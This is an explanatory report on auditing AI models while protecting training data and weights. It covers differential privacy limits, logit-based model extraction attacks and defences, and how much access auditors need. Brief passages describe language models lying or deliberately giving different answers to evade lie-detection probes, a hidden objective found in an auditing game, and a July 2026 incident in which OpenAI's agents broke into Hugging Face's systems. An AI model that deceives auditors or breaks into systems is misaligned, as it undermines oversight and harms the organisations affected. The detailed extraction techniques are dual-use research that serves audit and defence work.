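A developer calculates ε from the amount of noise, the clipping and how it samples the data. The calculation is valid only if the code adds noise, clips and samples as described. For example, if a programming error makes the code clip the average of a batch instead of each example, one unusual record could have far more influence than the calculated ε allows.

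An auditor can look for such errors by inserting a canary, such as a line of random characters, and testing whether the model's behaviour gives it away. In the most direct version, the auditor trains the model 1,000 times with the record and 1,000 times without it, then runs a membership test on every copy. Rearranging the limit on membership tests gives

ε ≥ ln((true-positive rate − δ) / false-positive rate)

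Suppose the test returns "present" for 60 of 1,000 models trained with the record and 10 of 1,000 trained without it. The true-positive rate is 6 percent and the false-positive rate is 1 percent, which gives an estimate for epsilon of ln 6, or about 1.8. To allow for chance, the auditor has to use the lowest plausible true-positive rate, about 4.6 percent, and the highest plausible false-positive rate, about 1.8 percent. This gives a lower bound on epsilon of about 0.9 at 95 percent confidence.

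If the developer had claimed ε = 0.5, this result would be strong evidence that the claim was false. If the developer had claimed ε = 2, the result would be consistent with that claim, but also with a true ε of 20. A better membership test might have separated the two groups more clearly, and a different record might have affected the model more. The guarantee has to hold for every record and every attack, and the auditor has tried only one of each. According to Liu and colleagues, membership tests provide a lower bound on the risk and differential privacy provides an upper bound.

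The number of training runs also limits what the test can show. Even if the test were right about all 2,000 models, a false-positive rate of up to 0.37 percent would still be plausible, so the lower bound on ε would be only about 5.6. A test of this size could not refute a claim of ε = 8.

Another method takes less compute and is better suited to large models. It uses a coin toss to decide whether to include each of many records in a single training run, then tests how well an attacker can tell the included records from those left out. Because the records may influence one another, this method needs more cautious statistics and often gives a lower bound. Google's library for private training, some components of which were used in VaultGemma, includes auditing tools, according to Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy*.

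To confirm a claimed ε, an auditor would have to check the derivation, the code and the unit of protection. The US standards institute NIST has published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) for people who need to assess such claims.

### Small groups and rare failures

For a rate over n records, the scale of the noise is 1/(n × ε). If ε is set so that the noise moves a rate over 10,000 records by a tenth of a percentage point, the same ε can make a rate over 50 records useless.

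Suppose 50 of the 10,000 conversations are in Welsh. The model reveals personal data in 3 percent of all conversations but in 10 of the 50 Welsh ones, or 20 percent. At ε = 0.1, the noise added to the Welsh rate has a scale of 20 percentage points. The published Welsh rate has a 21 percent chance of being 3 percent or lower, which would make the model look no worse in Welsh than overall. It is just as likely to be 37 percent or higher.

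The noise also hides rare failures, even if the auditor uses all the data. If the model gave instructions for a weapon in 5 of the 10,000 conversations, the rate is 0.05 percent and the noise has a scale of 0.1 percentage points. There is a 30 percent chance that the published rate is zero or negative. If the model never failed, there is the same chance that the published rate is 0.05 percent or more. Readers could not confidently tell the two models apart from the published rates, although they could from exact counts.

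The auditor can use more of the budget where precision matters most. At ε = 1, the noise on the Welsh rate has a scale of 2 points, and the chance that it hides the problem falls to about one in 10,000. However, this weakens protection for those 50 people, who may already be easier to identify than the rest. The ε values for different languages' rates don't add up if each person's conversations are all in one language and the language itself is not secret, because each record then affects only one rate. Collecting more Welsh conversations also helps, since with 1,000 of them the noise would have a scale of one point at ε = 0.1.

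An auditor who sees the exact counts and adds noise only for publication can still investigate all five dangerous answers and report them confidentially to a regulator. If the developer adds noise before sharing the results, the auditor may never learn that there was anything to investigate. If the auditor wrote the 10,000 test conversations, they contain no users' records to protect, so adding noise to the failure rate would make the audit less accurate with no privacy benefit for users.

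## Why differential privacy does not hide weights, architecture or overall facts

NIST describes differential privacy as a way to quantify the risk to individuals whose information appears in a dataset. The guarantee compares training runs on two datasets that differ in one record, and limits how much the output can depend on that record. It does not cover anything the two runs have in common, including developer secrets such as the architecture. A developer could therefore print the model's hidden dimension next to every answer without raising ε.

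Google published the weights of its privately trained model, and the *VaultGemma* report lists 26 layers, a hidden dimension of 1,152 and a vocabulary of 256,128 tokens. Publishing these details and the weights does not weaken the guarantee of ε ≤ 2. If Google had kept the weights and architecture secret but returned full logits, slightly more than 1,152 logit vectors would have been enough to find the hidden dimension. The same vectors would also have been enough to recover the last layer's 295 million weights, up to the unknown matrix G. Anyone who copied all the model's weights would get a model with the same privacy guarantee.

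*AUTOLYCUS* (2023) describes an attack that uses explanations of simple models' decisions to extract the models. In its experiments, adding noise to the training data, with ε between 1 and 1.1, did not prevent extraction or noticeably move the models' decision boundaries. Adding enough noise to the explanations could prevent extraction, but it harmed the explanations more than it hindered the attack.

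### Treating any two models as neighbours

The developer could change the guarantee to hide the weights and architecture, by treating any two models as neighbours and adding enough noise that both would produce any given output with almost the same probability. But this would also hide what the auditor is looking for.

Suppose an auditor has to tell a compliant model from a non-compliant one with an error rate of at most 5 percent each way. The verdict "non-compliant" must then have a probability of at least 0.95 for the non-compliant model and at most 0.05 for the compliant one. If δ is zero, the guarantee requires

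0.95 ≤ e^ε × 0.05

so e^ε must be at least 19, and ε at least ln 19, or about 2.94. *SoK* (2022), which compares formal definitions of privacy attacks, gives an equivalent limit:

true-positive rate − false-positive rate ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1)

At ε = ln 19 and δ = 0, the right-hand side is 18/20, or 0.9, which is the difference between 0.95 and 0.05. The table shows the lowest error rate an auditor could achieve in both directions.

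| Total ε for the audit | Lowest possible error each way |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% |
| 1 | 26.9% |
| 2 | 11.9% |
| 2.94 | 5.0% |
| 4.6 | 1.0% |

The limit applies to all the answers together, because the auditor calculates the verdict from them. At a total ε of 1, the auditor would be wrong at least 27 percent of the time, however many queries the developer allowed.

A developer could release a single verdict at ε = 2.94 by reversing the correct one with 5 percent probability. More detailed results are much harder to protect. Reversing each of ten verdicts independently with the same probability would give ε = 29.4 for two models that differ on all ten, which is practically no protection. Two models' test scores could differ by up to 100 percentage points, so the Laplace method would need noise with a scale of 34 points at ε = 2.94. Adding test questions would not help, because the largest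 possible difference would still be 100 points.

### Treating only similar models as neighbours

A weaker guarantee could compare only models that are already similar. Suppose two models are neighbours if their scores on an agreed test differ by at most one percentage point. At ε = 0.5, the published score needs noise with a scale of two points. A compliant model that scores 60 and a non-compliant one that scores 70 are ten steps apart, so the guarantee between them weakens to ε = 5. An auditor who draws the line at 65 would be wrong about 4 percent of the time. With this noise, the auditor could not keep the error rate to 5 percent for models less than about nine points apart.

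This protects the exact score and hides small updates to the model, because the score is the only result. To protect weights in an interface that returns logits, the developer could treat models with the same architecture and slightly different weights as neighbours. That would hide the last digits of each weight, but a copy with slightly wrong weights may work almost as well as the original. It would not hide the architecture, since models of different widths would not be neighbours. The developer would also have to prove how much a small change in the weights could alter an answer. Small changes can grow from layer to layer, so the provable limit might require far more noise than the typical effect would.

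### Groups of related records

Even for training data, the guarantee weakens when several records share a secret. To compare two datasets that differ in k records, one can change the records one at a time. Each step multiplies the probability by at most e^ε and adds δ, which later steps multiply in turn. After k steps,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^(kε) × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ × (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε))

This multiplies ε and also raises δ from about 10⁻¹⁰ to about 2 × 10⁻⁵ for a sequence that appears seven times in VaultGemma's training data. At 13 sequences, which hold about 10,000 words, much less than a novel, δ exceeds 1 and the formula no longer guarantees anything. A calculation based on the actual training noise might give a better limit, and text can remain private even without a guarantee.

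Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 records behind a published rate come from one company's archive. To protect the whole archive at ε = 1, the auditor needs ε = 0.001 for each record, which means adding noise with a scale of 10 percentage points to the rate. The archive can change the rate by at most 10 percentage points, so this noise hides almost everything the archive contributed.

A publisher may therefore be able to use dataset inference to show that a developer trained on its archive, even if private training hides each article. The test would probably need more articles, because private training weakens the trace each one leaves. So private training does not reliably conceal which large sources a developer used.

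### Overall facts about the training data

An overall fact, such as the share of text in one language, depends on even more records. In a dataset of a million documents, raising the French share from 5 to 20 percent means replacing 150,000 of them. A guarantee for single records has almost no effect at that scale and isn't meant to hide such facts. In slides on the NIST guidelines, Near and colleagues define a privacy-preserving analysis as one that, among other things, gives useful information about the population.

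Property inference is the attempt to learn overall facts about the training data from a model. *Formalizing Distribution Inference Risks* (2021) explains that it targets the distribution the training data came from, whereas membership inference targets particular records. *SoK* shows that a model that resists the attacks in the definition of differential privacy also resists, to some degree, membership inference, guesses about a person's attributes and reconstruction of records. Such a model does not necessarily resist property inference, the only exception among the attacks the paper compares.

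In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) tested property inference on language models fine-tuned on conversations between patients and doctors. In the 29,791 conversations where the patient's gender was clear, 64 percent of the patients were female. They also tried to infer how common mental disorders, digestive disorders and childbirth were in a larger set.

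The simpler attack gives the model a neutral opening, such as a patient telling the doctor that they have a medical question. The attacker collects many continuations, labels the patient in each as female or male, and calculates the share of each. With 1,000 labelled continuations, a share of 64 percent would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, though the model's bias could add a larger error. The attack was highly effective on models trained to write both sides of the conversation.

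Models trained only to write the doctor's replies are less likely to imitate the patients. For these models, Huang and colleagues had more success with a method that uses other models as a reference. The attacker fine-tunes models on similar conversations with known shares of female patients and counts how often certain words appear in their answers. The attacker then trains another model to predict the share from these counts and applies it to the target's word counts. This requires similar data and knowledge of how the developer trained the target, and an auditor might have both.

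*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) argues that property inference is not a significant privacy risk, because it reveals nothing specific about any one person. The paper makes an exception for data from one or a few people, such as health measurements on a single phone. The argument is sound for individuals, but it does not address commercial secrets. A hospital may not want to reveal how many of its patients have HIV, and a developer may not want competitors to learn the mix of sources in its training data.

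Other researchers have proposed ways to hide overall facts. *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms* (2022) presents ways to add noise, and *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (2026) proposes further training to change the model's behaviour. If such a defence hid the share of French text, an auditor could no longer use the model's outputs to check a developer's claim about that share.

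### Noise on logits

A developer can also add random noise to the logits it returns. This is often called differential privacy, but the name is correct only if the noise is large enough to hide the biggest change one record could cause. In an ordinary model, nobody knows how big that change could be. If training on one letter containing a phone number raised the logit of the number's next digit by 10, noise with a standard deviation of 1 would not hide the increase.

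Fresh noise on every answer is easy to reduce. If an auditor submits the same prompt m times and averages the results, the standard deviation falls from σ to

σ / √m

With σ = 1, it takes 100 repetitions to reach 0.1 and 10,000 to reach 0.01.

Repeating a prompt doesn't help the auditor if the developer computes the noise from the prompt and a secret key, because the same prompt then always gets the same noise. But the auditor can add a space or rephrase a sentence, which changes the noise completely and the true logits only slightly. The auditor can also combine the outputs of different prompts to find the hidden dimension, h. Independent noise adds the same variance, σ², in every direction, while the model's own logits vary in only h directions. With enough prompts, the auditor can find h by counting the directions with variance above σ². This fits Khilar's experiment, in which even heavy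 noise did not hide the hidden dimension.

Carlini and colleagues tested extraction of the last layer from GPT-2, ada and babbage with added noise that stayed the same for each prompt, at standard deviations from about 0.0001 to 1. More noise made the extracted matrix less accurate, but they did not measure how much it reduced the models' usefulness. By a rough calculation, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 typically changes the odds between two tokens by a factor of about 1.15. At a standard deviation of 1, the factor is about 4, which would badly distort any test that relies on probabilities.

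Rounding the weights did not help either. When the researchers stored LLaMA 7B in 8 or 4 bits per weight instead of 16, they found the same hidden dimension with the same number of queries. Rounding changes the numbers in W, but W still has the same number of columns.

Noise can disguise the hidden dimension if the developer designs it for that purpose. Carlini and colleagues added 256 columns to the last layer of GPT-2 Small and fed them random numbers, which made its 768 dimensions look like 1,024. The extra values can be small enough to leave the predictions almost unchanged. However, if the random numbers are fresh each time, an auditor could repeat one prompt and compare the answers. Only the 256 false dimensions would vary, so the auditor could count and subtract them. Computing the random numbers from the prompt would prevent this. Even then, the original columns of W would shape the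 logits, and the disguise would not protect the model's abilities.

### Noise that misleads the copy

*Model Privacy* (Wang, Yang and Ding, 2025) compares kinds of noise that give users' answers the same average squared error, U. When an attacker copies the model by fitting a polynomial to n answers, independent noise leaves the copy with an error on the order of U/n. Adding the same constant to every answer leaves an error of about U, no matter how many answers the attacker collects. With U = 0.25 and 500 answers, the copy's error is roughly 0.0005 under independent noise and 0.25 under constant noise. Noise designed around the attacker's method can push the error above U.

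They also tested defences on a hate-speech detector trained on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments. With no defence, 1,000 queries were enough to build a copy with 85 percent accuracy. Randomly shuffling some of the predicted probabilities hardly hindered the attacker. Shifting every answer towards the most common class worked much better, and the resulting copy put most comments in that class.

Independent noise averages out for both an auditor and the attacker, but a constant shift would distort the results for both. A shift that adds three percentage points to a model's measured failure rate will still add three points after a million questions. The developer could tell the auditor the size of the shift, but the auditor could then also subtract it when copying the model.

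Another approach adds noise only near a decision boundary, where small changes in the input reveal the most about a classifier. The boundary differentially private layer reverses the label of inputs in this zone with a fixed probability. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model theft, calls this a form of differential privacy, but the layer makes nearby inputs hard to distinguish and does not protect training records. *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (2022) describes an experiment with ε = 0.01 in which the layer reversed nearly half the labels in the zone, making answers there almost random, while answers elsewhere stayed correct. According to *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* (2020), the extraction rate could still approach 90 percent with many queries. An auditor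 who studies borderline cases, such as requests that a model only just refuses, would lose the most useful answers.

*Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization* (2026) studies systems that predict costs and return the best decision. When an input is near a boundary between decisions, the defence picks at random from a set of neighbouring decisions and stores the choice. Every later query with the same set gets the same answer, even if the input is slightly different. This resists both repeated queries and slightly varied ones, but the stored answer may be wrong, and an auditor cannot correct it by repeating the query.

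### What each kind of noise protects

The column for any two models assumes a total ε well below 2.94.

| Secret | Private training | Noise that hides any two models from each other | Fresh noise on logits | Noise on logits fixed for each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One training record | Protected up to ε | Protected | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| Group of k records | Weakens to kε | Protected | No guarantee | No guarantee |
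| Overall fact about the data | Visible | Protected, so the auditor cannot check it | Visible across many answers | Visible across varied prompts |
| Hidden dimension | Visible | Protected | Visible with enough queries | Visible with enough prompts, unless the noise imitates extra dimensions |
| Weights | No protection | Protected | Extraction takes more queries | Repetition fails, but varied prompts reduce the error |
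| Abilities | No protection | Protected, so the auditor cannot measure them reliably | Written answers can still train a copy | Written answers can still train a copy |

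## Restricting logits and log-probabilities

A developer can withhold some of its model's scores, or remove the options that let users manipulate them, instead of distorting the scores. The 2024 attack on the last layer combined log-probabilities with logit bias, so removing either one makes the attack harder. Carlini et al. and Finlayson et al. both examined what such changes would achieve.

### What each restriction stops

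| Restriction | What it stops | What remains possible | What users lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| No logit bias | All known methods of recovering full outputs | Reading the number format from the top scores | Steering the model towards or away from chosen tokens |
| Logit bias or log-probabilities, but not both in one query | The cheapest recovery methods | Recovery at ten or more times the cost | Seeing how a bias changes the probabilities |
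| A block-list instead of logit bias | Pushing chosen tokens into the top k | Calculating some blocked tokens' probabilities, if the interface updates its scores | Making a token more likely, or only slightly less likely |
| Top-k scores only | Reading full logits directly | Full recovery, if logit bias is available | Probabilities of unlikely tokens |
| Rounded scores | Reading the number format, and methods that rely on tiny changes | Recovery with a large logit bias | A little precision |
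| Text only, without logit bias | All attacks that need scores | Estimating probabilities from many samples | Measures of the model's confidence |
| A different last layer | Finding the hidden dimension from the outputs | Learning from the scores in other ways | Identifying the model by its subspace |

None of these restrictions prevents distillation, which works with written answers.

Customers use logit bias to keep a model's output in a fixed format, or to imitate fine-tuning by shifting the probabilities. Finlayson and colleagues warn that removing logit bias could make an interface much less useful. Carlini and colleagues say that other settings, such as an unrestricted temperature, might also leak logits. Suppose one token's logit is 10 below another's. At a temperature of 1, the lower token appears about 22,000 times less often, but at 5, only about 7 times less often. Someone could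 count both tokens in many samples and calculate the gap between their logits, though covering a whole vocabulary this way would take a huge number of queries.

If the developer hides log-probabilities but keeps logit bias, the attack still works, though it takes more queries. Finlayson and colleagues point out that this protection weakens once anyone has found the model's subspace. At 3.7 queries per logit, recovering a full output would then take about 15,000 queries instead of 370,000.

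OpenAI has set a precedent for forbidding a combination of options. It once let users request log-probabilities together with "echo", an option that returned the prompt as part of the reply, so a user could score any text in one query. According to Carlini and colleagues, OpenAI blocked the combination in 2023 but still allowed each option separately. An auditor checking whether a model has memorised a 50-token passage now needs 50 queries instead of one.

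Carlini and colleagues say that a block-list would prevent their attack while preserving some uses of logit bias. This depends on whether the software calculates the log-probabilities before or after it blocks tokens. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.60 and the user blocks another token with a probability of 0.02. If the software then rescales the remaining probabilities, the top token rises to 0.60/0.98, or about 0.612. The user can then calculate the blocked token's probability as 1 − 0.60/0.612, or about 0.02. Returning the log-probabilities from before the blocking would avoid this leak.

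Rounding each log-probability to two decimal places introduces a typical error of about 0.003. This hides the fine pattern that reveals the number format. It also stops the calculation with blocked tokens from working for most tokens, because blocking a token with a probability below about 0.5 percent changes the top score by less than half a rounding step. But an attacker who uses a large logit bias to push tokens into the top five can still learn each logit to within about 0.01. Auditors also lose little accuracy, because the rounding errors in 50 log-probabilities typically add up to about 0.02, which changes the estimated probability of a 50-token passage by about 2 percent.

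Changing the last layer removes the weakness, which exists because the hidden dimension is smaller than the vocabulary. Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing the last layer with two. The first would expand the hidden vector to more numbers than there are tokens and apply a nonlinear function, and the second would turn the result into logits. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the final matrix would need over 10 billion weights, compared with about 410 million for an ordinary last layer with a hidden dimension of 4,096. Finlayson and colleagues point to models that work on bytes instead of tokens. A byte has only 256 possible values, fewer than the hidden dimension of a typical large model, so the logits can vary freely. But the developer would have to train a new model.

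### What public interfaces return in 2026

OpenAI still documents both options for its chat interface. Users can add a bias between −100 and 100 to a token's logit and can request log-probabilities for a reply's tokens, with up to 20 alternatives per position. The 2024 attack may no longer work, however, because OpenAI changed its interface after learning of it. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference also warns that newer reasoning models may not support every option. Requests for either log-probabilities or logit bias have failed on several of these models.

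Google, by contrast, announced log-probabilities for Gemini models on Vertex AI, its cloud service for businesses, in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*). The Google Cloud reference describes a setting for the number of top candidates, and LangChain, which makes software for connecting applications to language models, gives its range as 1 to 20. The 2025 paper on the ellipse signature seems to have overlooked Vertex AI when it named OpenAI as the only major provider that still offered log-probabilities.

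However, Google's support is uneven. A user's post on its developer forum, *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, reports that a newer Google interface lacks these settings. In an older thread, *Get logprobs at output token level*, a user of Gemini 1.5 reached a daily limit after three requests for log-probabilities. An auditor who relies on a public interface can therefore lose access to a method when the developer releases a new model or interface.

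### What a top-k list leaves undetermined

Nie and colleagues calculated how much a top-k list reveals about the complete distribution for one token. They began with an interface that returns raw scores for the k most likely tokens, without the normalising term that turns scores into probabilities. Let l be the size of the vocabulary, τ the lowest score on the list and Z the sum of exp(score) over the list. None of the l − k hidden tokens can have a score above τ, so their total probability lies between zero and

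U = (l − k) · exp(τ) / (Z + (l − k) · exp(τ))

By the theorem, U is also the largest possible total variation distance between two distributions that fit the list. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of tokens. The distance reaches U when the hidden tokens have zero probability in one distribution and all have the score τ in the other.

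For example, suppose a model has a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, and the interface returns two scores, 5 and 0. Z is then about 149. Each of the other 998 tokens can add at most 1 to the sum, so U is 998/1,147, or 0.87. Together, the hidden tokens could have anywhere from 0 to 87 percent of the probability.

Log-probabilities remove most of this uncertainty. If the interface reports that the top token has a probability of 0.95, the token five points below it has a probability of about 0.006. Together they account for 95.6 percent, leaving 4.4 percent for the hidden tokens. The user doesn't know how the model divides this remainder, but two distributions that fit the list can now differ by at most 0.044.

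Nie and colleagues measured both kinds of ambiguity at 3,200 positions on their small mathematics model, which has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. U averaged 0.908 with 20 raw scores and 0.809 even with 100. With 20 true log-probabilities, the ambiguity averaged only 0.176. This lower figure is the relevant one for most interfaces, because OpenAI's and Google's return log-probabilities.

An attacker who knows a related model can also narrow the range. If the attacker knows the open model that the developer fine-tuned, and assumes that fine-tuning raised no hidden token's logit by more than 1, the ambiguity for 20 raw scores falls from 0.908 to 0.492. The assumption was wrong in this test, because fine-tuning had raised some logit by more than 5 at 21 percent of positions.

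Total variation gives little weight to unlikely tokens, but the calculation that recovers the last layer can use a very unlikely token's logit just as effectively as any other. The values 0.908 and 0.176 therefore don't measure how well a top-k list protects the last layer.

### Completing the lists from many prompts

An attacker might try to combine the top-k lists from many prompts into full logit vectors. Nie and colleagues show that this doesn't help if the distributions at different positions are unrelated, because each list then limits only its own position. But real logit vectors all lie in the same h-dimensional subspace, so they are related.

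This relationship is not enough to recover the last layer from short lists. Each new prompt gives the attacker 20 scores but also adds an unknown hidden vector, which might have 4,096 numbers. Almost any guess at the last layer can match those 20 scores exactly with a suitable hidden vector, so the attacker cannot use the scores to rule out a wrong guess, even with a million such lists. The attacker does know that tokens left off the list score lower than those on it, but this gives only upper bounds on their scores. Once a list contains more scores than the model has hidden dimensions, a wrong guess at the last layer will usually fail to fit.

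An approximate reconstruction may be easier, because Golowich and colleagues found that scores from some prompts can help predict those from others. Nie and colleagues list this structure as one possible way around their limit, and they leave open how much an attacker could gain by choosing each query based on earlier answers.

### Measuring rare behaviour without log-probabilities

Restricting logits and log-probabilities makes it much harder for auditors to measure rare behaviour. Suppose a model starts its answer to a dangerous request with "Sure" once in 10,000 tries. An interface that returns this token's log-probability, about −9.2, reveals that frequency in one query. An auditor who sees only text needs about 30,000 replies for a 95 percent chance of seeing the word at least once, and about a million to estimate its frequency to within roughly 10 percent.

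Cooper, Lemley and colleagues did the same for book passages. The approach works less well for behaviour that can take many forms, because the probability of one harmful sentence may be much lower than the combined probability of all harmful answers. It is also harder to apply to models that reason before they answer, because the probability of "Sure" depends on that reasoning and the auditor has to average over many samples of it. If the auditor sees only the 20 most likely tokens, "Sure" may not be among them.

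### How much access three kinds of audit needed

Goyal and colleagues tested how audit quality depends on access, the number of queries and computing power. For each combination, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job, then tested it on new cases. They repeated each combination 64 times with different random choices. A better method might achieve more than these probes with the same access.

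In one task, the probe estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data and gave the probe 4 to 100 queries per estimate. More access to logits and hidden layers reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and for larger probes, more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. This makes sense because the gap is an average over the model's outputs, so looking inside the model adds little. A developer that restricts scores would therefore do little harm to such an audit if it allowed enough queries.

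Another task was to detect a dishonest developer, who sometimes returned the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor submitted. The substitute was the most similar input for which the classifier gave the opposite prediction with about the same confidence. The researchers used 1,500 small classifiers and measured by AUC how well the probe separated manipulated responses from honest ones.

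With predictions alone, the AUC stayed at about 0.50, no better than guessing, regardless of the number of queries or the size of the probe. On average, adding the logit raised the AUC by 0.08, and adding the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first hidden layer added 0.05, probably because it retains the most information about the input. More queries helped up to about 100 per model. But the probe processed each response separately, so an auditor who compared the answers to many similar inputs might find inconsistencies that the probe missed.

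The third task was detecting lies by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion weights: Mistral Small 3.1, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5. The probe learned from transcripts in which the models answered whether a statement was true, sometimes after an instruction to deceive. Its input was the question and the reply, but not the instruction. At higher levels of access, the input also included a short summary of the reply's log-probabilities, then the activations of the last hidden layer and of layers further inside the model.

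The last hidden layer raised the AUC by 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. The table shows that a large number of transcripts did not fully make up for the missing layer.

| Access | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| With the last hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

The benefit of full access also varied between models. With the reply text alone, the AUC was 0.91 for Gemma and 0.78 for Mistral. Full access added 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 to the AUC.

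These high scores did not carry over to other kinds of lie. Goyal and colleagues tested the same probes on models that denied knowing the answer to a harmful question, deliberately chose a different answer under similar pressure, or contradicted their earlier description of themselves. With full access and 3,000 transcripts, the average AUC fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie to 0.67 on the new ones. For deliberately different answers, the AUC was 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, about the same as guessing.

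More access sometimes made the results worse. On deliberately different answers, the probes did best with log-probabilities alone, and adding activations lowered their performance. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the eight numbers summarising the log-probabilities describe an answer in general terms, while activations let the probe learn details of one kind of lie. An auditor who has only examples of instructed lies could therefore gain little from activations in a real investigation, where nobody knows in advance how the model might deceive.

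### Clinical models audited through their scores

Two studies from November 2026 suggest that scores alone can be enough to audit a small model. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial to predict death or disability. They made 24 copies and planted one flaw in each, such as predictions that were too low for one group of patients. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times, using a tool that returned only the audited model's predictions, expressed as log-odds. For a yes-or-no prediction, the log-odds are the logit.

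GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits. All three failures were on the same model, whose flaw was the smallest of its kind. A script the researchers wrote found all 24 flaws, but they had designed it to detect the three kinds they planted. The prompt also told GPT-6 Astra to look for these kinds of flaw, so its score doesn't show how well it would find an unexpected one.

The audits also produced many false or minor alarms. The researchers set a test in advance, and 60 percent of the 1,089 reported problems they could check failed it. Most of those that failed described real but small effects, and 15 percent of all the checked reports described something the researchers could not find in the model. An auditor using this method would need enough further queries to verify each report.

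The developer might also worry that an audit could produce a copy of the model. In each audit, GPT-6 Astra wrote a simpler formula that imitated the model. These formulas had a median of 128 terms and explained, on average, 97.6 percent of the variation in the models' log-odds on new patients. The explanation that made the audit useful was therefore also a close copy of the model. Copying a model with 25 clinical inputs is far easier than copying a language model, but for a small model, access to accurate scores can reveal most of what the developer wants to protect.

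Access to the weights added little in these tests. For the two neural networks without planted flaws, formulas written with access to the weights explained 95.1 percent of the variation, compared with 94.7 percent for formulas based on queries. An earlier study, *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026), used simulated networks with up to 38,401 weights. GPT-6 Astra found the planted relationship in all 39 runs in which it could run calculations, whether it saw the weights or only the predictions. Without a calculation tool, it became unreliable at 3,457 weights, even though its prompt contained all of them.

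### The dispute over black-box access

Stephen Casper and others argued in 2024 that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits, because weights, activations and gradients allow stronger attacks and a closer examination of how a model works. According to Goyal and colleagues, other researchers treat black-box access as the necessary minimum or think the right level of access depends on the question. The evidence from language models is mixed. In an auditing game that Goyal and colleagues cite, a team with a language model's weights and training data found its hidden objective, but a team with only the ordinary interface did not. They also cite a comparison in which deception detectors with access to a model's internals were only slightly better than those without it.

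Developers object that access exposes trade secrets and personal data. This objection is strong for activations, which an auditor could use to solve for the weights of whole layers. It is much weaker for 20 log-probabilities if the auditor can't set logit bias, because nobody has shown how to recover the last layer from those alone. The risk of distillation doesn't justify withholding these log-probabilities either, since the auditor already receives the written answers.

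In practice, auditors may be denied access much more basic than logits. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers then investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers could address only seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the researchers' report.

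Developers who sign the EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to give independent evaluators adequate free access to their most capable models for monitoring risks after release. This includes access to any chains of thought and to the versions with the fewest safeguards. Signing is voluntary, and the access evaluators get depends heavily on how developers and regulators interpret "adequate".

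### Middle courses

One compromise is to return log-probabilities but not let users set logit bias, as public interfaces could do for every model. An auditor could reasonably ask for more than 20 log-probabilities per position. If the auditor received 1,000 and the model's hidden dimension were 4,096, each list would still be too short to rule out a wrong guess at the last layer, although an approximate reconstruction might become easier. The auditor would see many more unlikely tokens, and rounding the values to two decimal places would hide the number format without affecting the audit much.

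A developer could instead return log-probabilities for a short, fixed list of tokens, such as "Yes", "No" and the letters of multiple-choice answers. If the list has 10 tokens, the collected vectors have a rank of at most 10, whether the hidden dimension is 1,000 or 10,000. The auditor can also see a listed token's probability when the token is far too unlikely to appear in a top-20 list, so a fixed list is well suited to measuring a known rare behaviour that begins with a particular word.

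The list has to stay the same for the whole audit. If the auditor could choose 10 new tokens for each query, 10,000 queries would reveal all 100,000 logits for a prompt. Several auditors with different lists could do the same by sharing results, so the developer should limit the total number of different tokens across all of them. The limit should not depend on the model's hidden dimension, since a limit just below that dimension would reveal its size. However, with a fixed list, the auditor cannot detect behaviour they didn't anticipate, and the developer can see what they are looking for.

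Lie detection needs activations, which neither kind of list provides. The auditor could send a trained probe to the developer, which would run it on its own machines and return only the probe's scores. This would let the auditor use the last hidden layer without receiving a copy of its activations. But the auditor would have to trust the developer to run the probe on the right model and transcripts. In the experiment with dishonest developers, nobody could detect a substitution from the final predictions alone.

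## Limiting the number of queries and watching for extraction

A developer can also limit how many queries an auditor makes. To protect the model without harming the audit, the cap has to be higher than the number of queries the audit needs and lower than the number extraction needs. Whether such a cap is possible depends on how much information each answer contains and how rare the failures are that the auditor is looking for.

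### Comparing the two budgets

Suppose an auditor wants to show that a failure occurs in fewer than one in 10,000 uses. At exactly that rate, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials falls to 5 percent when

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 30,000

About 30,000 clean trials therefore support the claim with 95 percent confidence, if the prompts resemble real use. The table compares this budget with what an attacker needs. The first five rows assume a hidden dimension of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

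| Contents of each answer | What the attacker obtains | Queries | Compared with 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full logits for 500 tokens | Hidden dimension | About 10 | 1/3,000 |
| Full logits for one token | Hidden dimension | About 5,000 | 1/6 |
| Four logits | Hidden dimension | About 4.2 million | 140 times |
| One token chosen under logit bias, no scores | Hidden dimension | About 62 million | 2,100 times |
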